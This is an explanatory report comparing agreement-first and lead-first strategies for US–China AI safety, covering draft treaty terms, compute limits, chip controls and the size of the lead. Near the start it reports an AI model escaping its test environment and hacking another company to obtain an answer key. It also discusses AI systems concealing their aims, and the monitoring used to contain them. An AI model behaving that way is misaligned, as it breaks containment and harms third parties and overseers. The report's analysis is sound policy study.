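# Binding AI agreements with China or a democratic lead first: two rival safety strategies

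## What are the two strategies, and what do their supporters agree on?

The United States and China lead the world in building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the people closest to the technology think it could cause a global catastrophe. They disagree about what that means for relations between the two countries. A government has a reason to slow down if it fears the technology, and a reason to hurry if it fears a rival having it. Most people in this debate have both fears, so the question is whether Washington should negotiate limits with Beijing first or pull ahead first.

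The agreement-first camp consists of AI safety figures who prioritize a binding, verified US–China agreement to limit or halt AI development over gaining a lead. The lead-first camp wants democracies to secure a lead over China before, or instead of, relying on such an agreement.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The most common fear about superintelligence is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

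By July 2026, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment through previously undiscovered software flaws and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, in search of the test's answer key. In an interview that month for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said he expects later systems with longer-term aims to fail in far more ambitious ways. He also thinks that a capable system with the wrong aims might conceal them until it no longer needed to. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence of concealment, since people found out what the model had done.

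Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could accelerate progress. That would leave people less time to notice a mistake. It would also change the value of a lead, meaning the time a trailing country needs to reach the leading country's current capability. *2028* (2026), published in May by the AI company Anthropic, put American systems "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. A lead of several months would hardly matter in most industries, but it could mean a very large difference in ability if AI systems are doing the research.

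Both strategies work mainly through compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, while software is easy to copy and hard to monitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, points out in the *Summary* of its draft treaty that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML builds. The agreement-first camp would have inspectors count the chips and monitor their use. The lead-first camp would keep the chips out of China with export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad.

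Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. It matters here because international law binds states to the treaties they consent to, but no higher authority can force the United States or China to comply. In practice, an agreement binds them to the extent that its duties are precise, a breach would be detected, and the violator would lose more than it gained.

The two governments' agreements so far are much looser. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they settled on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the commitment to talk nor the principle about use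 caps what a company in either country may train.

### The two camps

MIRI strongly favors an agreement. It holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. If so, the builder's nationality hardly matters and a lead offers very little protection. States then face a coordination problem, because none gains from a rogue AI but none wants to fall behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance team, therefore sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications in use.

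Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, wants AI development to proceed more slowly under joint rules. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks a deal is possible partly because AI differs from nuclear weapons. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a country's own warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, but its own AI systems might well turn on it. Each side would then have a selfish reason for restraint, provided that both believe in the danger.

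Scientists form a looser part of the camp. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed red lines for AI development, including one that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These red lines fall far short of a treaty, but they show that researchers from the two countries can endorse the same limits.

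Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known figure in the lead-first camp. His company argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for everyone. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such AI for repression on a scale that once required many human enforcers. It wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months and expects safety talks with China to go best from that position.

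This position still allows for a deal. In December 2026 Amodei backed a pause on condition that it was global, verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He rated the chance of China's joining as "very low", but added "but we should try", according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026). His doubt is mostly about whether China would agree, and much less about whether an agreement would be worth having.

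An early and influential version of the lead-first argument appeared in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. He extrapolated the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms, and concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027. Very many copies of it, working in parallel, might then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued that whoever got there first would hold a decisive military advantage.

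He therefore concluded that governments would face an overwhelming temptation to break a treaty, because any government convinced enough of AI's power to take the safety risk seriously would also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. He argued that a country two months ahead could not risk stopping for safety work, while one two years ahead could use some of that time for it. The United States and its allies should therefore secure that lead first, he argued, and only then offer China and others a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules against proliferation.

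Anthropic's 2026 paper keeps much of that sequence but proposes different means. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demands were laboratories that could withstand Chinese espionage and, before long, a project run by the American government. Anthropic concentrates on chips and distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities.

### Positions along the range

The two camps are better understood as regions of a range than as fixed points.

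| Position | What it would mean | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Global ban | Frontier development shuts down everywhere | The "shut it all down" option that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours |
| Conditional halt | Dangerous development stops until it can proceed without catastrophic risk | The draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Agreed slower pace | Development continues under joint US–China limits | The plan of the AI Futures Project |
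| Lead, then negotiation | Democracies widen the gap and seek terms from strength | Anthropic; Aschenbrenner |
| Lead without negotiation | The leader spends a few months of its lead on safety, and may also sabotage its rival | Two fallback plans that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours |

Neighbouring positions on this range are often close. One of the scenario's authors wrote, in a discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, that a full shutdown was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Supporters of the two disagree mostly about how long a deal would last. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues against waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He notes that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years, and concludes that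 the parties should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. MIRI's supporters can reply that, under Plan A, those years would be spent building AI systems as able as the best human experts, the kind of step they consider too dangerous.

At the other end, Kokotajlo describes a policy of "burn the lead", under which Washington regulates its companies only as far as it can without letting China overtake, which he estimates would allow a delay of a few months at most. A harsher version adds sabotage of Chinese AI. Governments might choose either policy outright or fall back on it if talks collapse. In his group's scenarios, the talks do collapse, because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. Lead-first writers tend to assume that the obstacle would be Chinese cheating, but each country has to be able to verify the other's compliance.

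Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from people planning for different amounts of political will. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they assume. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, a lead secured by the US government one to three years, and a leading company's own head start two to nine months. Someone can hope for international cooperation and still work on plans that assume only months.

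Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, does not fit neatly anywhere on the range. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none tries. MAIM requires neither a signed treaty nor a large lead, although it can be combined with either. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) identifies the enforcement scheme in the AI Futures Project's deal as a version of MAIM.

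A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, presents another intermediate view, recommending that the two countries "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". That may work for accidents with military AI or for terrorist misuse, but it is harder to see how it could work for loss of control, where the danger comes from greater capability itself.

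### What both camps accept

Both camps think AI could cause a catastrophe, though they don't always have the same one in mind. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if his own plan goes ahead. Anthropic's paper on China is mostly about repression, cyberattacks and weapons, and barely mentions loss of control. Amodei has addressed that danger elsewhere. Since September 2026 he has argued for slower development, as researchers warn that self-improving systems could become hard to control. The difference in emphasis still matters, because the more someone thinks the danger depends on who holds the technology, the more they will value a lead.

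They also agree that an unregulated race is bad. Anthropic warns that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, companies will release models without prudent safety measures and governments will hesitate to regulate. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who favours a mutual agreement, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the two powers were in "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down first. Anthropic would end the close race by widening the gap, while Tegmark would end it by agreement. But a two-year lead over China would not by itself slow the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, complained about that race, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

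There is little dispute that a pause by a single company would not work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The disagreement is over a pause by a single country. Amodei rejects one. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress and would slow along with it. Anthropic's own account partly supports his argument, since the company says that distillation of American models explains much of why China is so close behind.

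The fourth shared belief is that the United States should not simply hand China advanced chips, but agreement on this is the weakest. Anthropic wants tighter export controls. MIRI's draft would have a joint technical body oversee every sale of advanced AI chips, with the power to refuse it. The AI Futures Project would send new chips only to licensed data centres that both countries can audit. All three therefore oppose an uncontrolled flow of chips. Yet the 80,000 Hours summary lists "enforcing or repealing export controls" among useful American policies, which leaves open whether the AI Futures Project wants such controls before a deal. Under the deal, companies would publish their frontier research and other countries would catch up, an outcome that Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent.

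Both camps differ from people who want to win the race and dismiss the risk. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* plays clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the United States wants to keep its lead and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Outside government, AI accelerationists have dismissed the AI Futures Project's plan as the work of "doomers", according to Semafor.

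The lead-first camp can be hard to tell apart from this group by its policies. Anthropic praises the administration's drive to export American AI and speaks of democracies "winning in 2028". But Anthropic wants the lead partly for leverage over Beijing and room for caution, whereas someone who sees no danger has no reason to give up any of it for safety. Amodei's readiness to pause if China does would be a fair test of which group he belongs to, but he expects that China won't. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already told Scientific American in June that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

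## What would a binding agreement require of the United States and China?

Amodei's condition for a pause is that it be global, verifiable and include China. That condition does not specify what each government would have to give up. The two most detailed proposals come from the agreement-first camp. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence until the world can build it safely, which could take decades. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI advance under joint limits to about the level of the best human experts, hold it there, and let it advance further only around 2040.

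### MIRI's draft: a halt

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Other countries take on the same duties but get no vote unless the Council admits them. The technical body can change the main limits without the Council's approval only when waiting would be dangerous, and only for thirty days.

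The central limits apply to training, which produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights. The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to the technical body, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Many of these models have public weights that no treaty could recall, but governments could still stop people from improving them much.

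These ceilings are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. A company in either country could keep selling access to its existing models but could not lawfully train their successors. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy and leave a margin for error.

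That margin shrinks as methods improve. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a training run at the ceiling could soon produce a model that once needed several times as much compute. The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would sort such work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in these fields and keep track of where they work now. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

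This may be the hardest demand for the United States to meet at home. The closest American precedent in the draft is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in the private sector. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that whether such secrecy is constitutional remains unresolved. The question might have reached the Supreme Court in 1979, when the government sued to stop a publication from revealing how the hydrogen bomb worked, but the government dropped the case.

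Hardware controls are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could not do much with current methods. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, but they would need approval to move the chips and would have to switch off any that inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the Council could cap annual production so that neither country could stockpile chips for a sudden push past the training limits. These controls depend on finding hidden clusters, which is a hard problem.

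The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep running. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that these models were not obviously able to advance AI research much by themselves. If that changed, they warned, governments would need more invasive controls over how people use models as well as how they train them. The assumption looks weaker now. In July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies were automating their own jobs first, and his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

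### Enforcement, withdrawal and conceded costs

The draft is weakest when the United States and China suspect each other of violations. Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's order. But the Council can give that order only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The same rule would presumably let either block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

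The United States and China would then each have to rely on their own efforts. Both would run independent intelligence operations with full access to the technical body's data. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules may act to stop the project. Except in an emergency, that party should first try measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

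Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, however, the United States and China have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so a promise by either to tolerate strikes on its own data centres would be much harder to rely on.

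A party could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers can fail, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. They suggest that the two powers could go further and install kill switches in each other's clusters.

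Nobody expects governments to accept all this at once. An appendix to the draft sketches one possible route in six stages:

1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.
2. The governments open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other of large training runs.
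3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. It builds superintelligence using the solutions.

By that scale, relations at the end of 2026 are somewhere in the first stage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

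Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of the full agreement in their draft. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

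They also concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, which the lead-first camp considers the largest drawback of an agreement. The lead would probably not disappear immediately, because American companies could keep running the models they had trained before the halt, and Chinese companies could not lawfully train equally capable ones. But the United States could no longer extend its lead or make it decisive.

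### Plan A: a slower climb with a long stop

Plan A requires less at first and more later. In the scenario, the two governments strike a deal in 2029 and declare where their compute is. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest that quotes the scenario at length, every country then pauses new training runs, probably by restricting data centres to running existing models, and negotiators use the time to write lasting rules.

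Training resumes in the early 2030s in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They go beyond that level around 2040 if they have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. If they haven't, the pause can continue indefinitely.

The plan stops at that level rather than earlier so that the AI systems can do the alignment research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the work. He thinks a few years might be enough for a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person.

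Nobody would know at first whether these systems were trustworthy, so Plan A relies mainly on containing them. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did, and that the data centres' connections would be so slow that smuggling a model's weights out over the network would take decades. He accepts that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, which is why the pause comes first.

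Plan A mostly relies on a procedure where MIRI's draft sets fixed numbers. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, though customers' conversations would stay private. If one country disliked what it saw, the two would, in the scenario's words, "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The post *total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the parties would decide on regulation. This approach could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also makes the agreement less binding in the ordinary sense, because a country can hardly breach a rule that the two sides have not yet agreed on.

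Plan A has no world regulator either. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Alexander expects the remaining countries to join as something close to observers, and to follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

The most unusual provisions cover what happens if the deal collapses. Compute would keep growing while the deal was in force, so Kokotajlo estimates that a collapse after several years could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Under Plan A, both sides would therefore destroy the data centres built since the signing, and each might hold a kill switch for the other's. In the scenario, they also build where the rival could easily intervene, with China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and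 Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own machines before they arrived.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in a supplement that building so much compute makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern, monitoring is reliable and the mutual destruction would happen. If the last condition fails, the agreement will have made the eventual race faster than the one it prevented.

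Plan A would also deliberately end the lead, by having companies in several countries catch up with the frontier so that no one company or government holds overwhelming power. It predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. The scenario assumes that the United States makes wise choices while China behaves realistically, so it can show why Beijing might sign but is little evidence that Washington would.

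The agreement would also require more social change than the word "slowdown" suggests. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and governments are limiting economic growth to one doubling a year. Around 2040, once the two governments are sure the AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. No arms control treaty has required anything comparable of a nuclear power. Under this arrangement, in Alexander's example, an AI could refuse to launch missiles for a leader attempting a coup.

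| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that advances general AI; existing models stay in use | At first, all new training; later, anything above a shared ceiling; from the mid-2030s, any advance beyond top human experts |
| For how long | No fixed term, potentially decades | A temporary pause after the deal, then a second from the mid-2030s to about 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved |
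| Who decides | A US–China council, by consensus | National regulators, under a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| What ends it | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus, controls on misuse and a globally monitored project | Confidence that the AI systems are fully aligned |
| If a party leaves | It gives up or disables its large clusters and remains open to attack | Both sides lose the data centres they built under the deal |

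In practice, the two proposals differ most sharply over publishing research. MIRI's draft would keep prohibited research unpublished, while Plan A would make nearly all frontier research public except the weights. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement objected that somebody would then probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A co-author replied that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support. Others pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress.

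Another participant in that discussion raised a problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and someone there discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know it, and each could secretly use it. MIRI's draft seems to have the same problem, because reports of accidental discoveries would go to a division in which every party has a representative.

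### What scientists and the public have asked for

No government has adopted either plan, and participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have asked for much less. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin started the series with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The series has now had five meetings.

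*Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* records that the first IDAIS meeting, in Oxford, produced a general call for global action. The 2024 meeting in Beijing went furthest towards a binding limit. Its red lines cover systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, or deceive their creators. A treaty could prohibit such systems, but developers may discover these behaviours only after training, and the red lines have no measurable threshold like MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate based in Canada, signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to the profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

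The Venice statement of September 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, focuses more on institutions. It calls on states to prepare for emergencies, support research on verification and set up a Safety Assurance Framework. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. That would bind companies if governments wrote it into law, but each government would judge its own companies. The text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also suggests denying market access as a penalty for failing to meet global standards. It adds that states will have to go further in the long run.

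Hinton and Yao both attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. Chinese and international scientists signed a statement there calling for red lines and research into AI that is safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter report on that month's World AI Conference. The latest statement, the London Declaration of 2026, addresses the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. Research into safe design is a safety commitment that would not limit what anyone builds. The red lines would limit it, but only once governments had defined them and agreed on what happens to a country that crosses one.

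The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public, goes further than the Beijing red lines. It calls for a ban on all development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. But it is a petition, and it sets no threshold and provides for no inspectors. Scher and colleagues present their draft as a description of how such a ban could work in practice, though it would leave the decision to end the ban to the governments on the Council, while the signatories want the public to have a say.

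### Could holdout countries defeat a halt?

A halt has to apply everywhere, because any country that refused to join could carry on and catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but left out everyone else, the next competitor would probably reach the present frontier within a couple of years.

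Under the proposal, not every country would have to sign. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips require. Members of the agreement could therefore refuse to supply chips and chipmaking equipment to any country that stayed out. Countries that joined could keep buying and using chips under supervision, which would give most countries a reason to sign. Taiwan is a delicate case because of its disputed status, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the drafters propose a similar arrangement for AI. If withholding chips and equipment failed, the coalition could turn to sanctions and finally to force.

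This is a good answer for most of the world. Alexander goes further, saying that no country besides the two powers can do much with AI, so including the others in Plan A is more a courtesy than a necessity. The answer gets weaker over time because each improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips a holdout needs. Scher and colleagues warn that if this trend continued unchecked, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Their argument about holdouts therefore depends on the research ban.

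The reply to the holdout objection works only if China has already agreed, which Amodei doubts it will do. The argument assumes a coalition that the United States and China lead together. China has its own chip designers and factories, including Huawei and SMIC, so an American-led coalition could slow it by denying it foreign chips and machines, but this would not produce a halt, and it is already the lead-first camp's policy.

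### How would a halt end?

Supporters of Plan A have a different complaint, that a halt gains time without enough of a plan for using it. If the agreement broke down before anyone had solved the underlying problem, the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. Plan A says this could plausibly happen within about a decade.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a mature field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They leave the details open, and one gap is serious. They argue that far tougher alignment problems are likely to appear only in much more capable systems, which nobody may train during the halt. Researchers could therefore build a long record of success on today's models and still have weak evidence about more capable ones.

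Plan A's solution is to build the expert-level systems and study them under guard. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because early systems of that kind might be unable to solve the hardest problems and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. They also doubt that anyone could be confident the systems were honestly trying to help. Someone who shares those doubts has reason to prefer a halt, even without a clear way to end it.

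Another proposal is to use a long halt to make people more intelligent. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant argued that this enhancement, by genetic or other means, was the purpose of such a halt, because wiser people would handle the decision better. Another participant, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. On that estimate, an agreement meant to last until then would very likely have to hold for more than 60 years, longer than almost all its signatories would live.

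Plan A is more favorable to a halt in two steps, in which governments would first stop making frontier AI more capable, then resume after several years with a plan for doing so safely. This is close to a longer version of the pause at the start of Plan A. Both proposals eventually depend on people being sure that an AI system is aligned, but neither includes an agreed test for that.

Scher and colleagues omit an end date partly on purpose, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, so they would prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it if alignment turned out to be easier. That would work smoothly only if both governments changed their minds at about the same time, since either could veto an early end or withdraw from the agreement.

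## How is a democratic lead supposed to make advanced AI safer?

MIRI's draft and Plan A both need China's signature. The lead-first strategy can start without it, because the United States and its allies already make the best chips and can decide who gets them. Anthropic set out the strategy in its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, and in June Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added a plan for a coalition of democracies. Neither text lays out the safety case step by step, but together they supply five premises:

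1. Compute largely decides how capable a country's AI is.
2. Tighter controls on chips and on distillation can widen the American lead to 12 to 24 months.
3. A wide lead relieves the pressure on companies and governments to cut corners on safety.
4. The leading country can shape the rules that others follow.
5. An authoritarian lead would itself be a catastrophe.

Only the third premise is about safety in the narrow sense. Someone who doesn't fear losing control of AI could accept the other four.

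Amodei's case for the fifth premise goes beyond repression inside China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he argued that nuclear weapons might not protect a country from a rival whose far better AI could perhaps find the country's submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. Defences would need comparable AI, and because each generation of AI helps to build the next, the first country with AI this powerful might extend its lead. He also worries about a balance of power, because each power could still repress its own people and be very hard to overthrow.

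The fourth premise depends mainly on trade. Anthropic expects countries that use American chips and models to adopt the norms that come with them. In its hopeful scenario, Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. But selling a model abroad gives a company much more influence over how that model behaves than over how a rival government trains its own models.

### How far ahead is the United States?

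The newest measurements put Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind American ones. Two of them come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an OpenAI model released the previous December, a gap of six months. In cyber skills, it matched an American model only four months older.

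The research group Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

Other reports make the two countries look almost level. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the difference between their best models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October. A small gap in scores can hide a large difference in ability if both sides find many of the questions easy. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, which CAISI keeps private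 so that developers cannot train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so an estimate of the gap in months depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth curve drawn through them all. CAISI also compares only publicly released models, so its figures leave out any unreleased models on either side.

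All of the recent estimates are under 12 months. The low end of Anthropic's target range is well above Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, and the high end is ten months above the widest gap Epoch AI has recorded.

### Could chip controls widen the gap?

Anthropic bases the first premise on more than a decade in which AI improved steadily as developers used more compute. One objection is that a shortage of chips will push Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding those methods takes experiments, which require compute. As AI systems do more of the research, the country with more chips will also be able to run more of them as researchers.

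China's own chips don't yet come close to filling the gap. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures assume Huawei makes many more chips than most analysts expected.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, the 2028 figure would be about 11%. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis are more optimistic and think China could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. These dies don't include memory, so the estimate is compatible with a memory shortage. Nvidia,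 which has a commercial interest in selling to China, insists that China can build competitive AI systems at scale, but The Wire China (2026) reports that Huawei's output would fall far short of Nvidia's even on Nvidia's own numbers.

These percentages describe two manufacturers, and national totals are harder to estimate. Anthropic cites a study's forecast that the United States will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

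Early in 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a rough calculation suggests that a developer with one eleventh of the leader's compute and no new chips would need about 21 months to match the leader's present model, within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. The wait would be shorter if the developer added chips, and longer if the leader kept its better methods secret.

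By the same calculation, a six-month gap corresponds to only a twofold disadvantage in compute, yet Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage. If that is roughly right, Chinese companies are doing far better than their share of the world's chips would predict. Either compute matters less than Anthropic believes, or the companies are getting help from somewhere else.

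### Smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation

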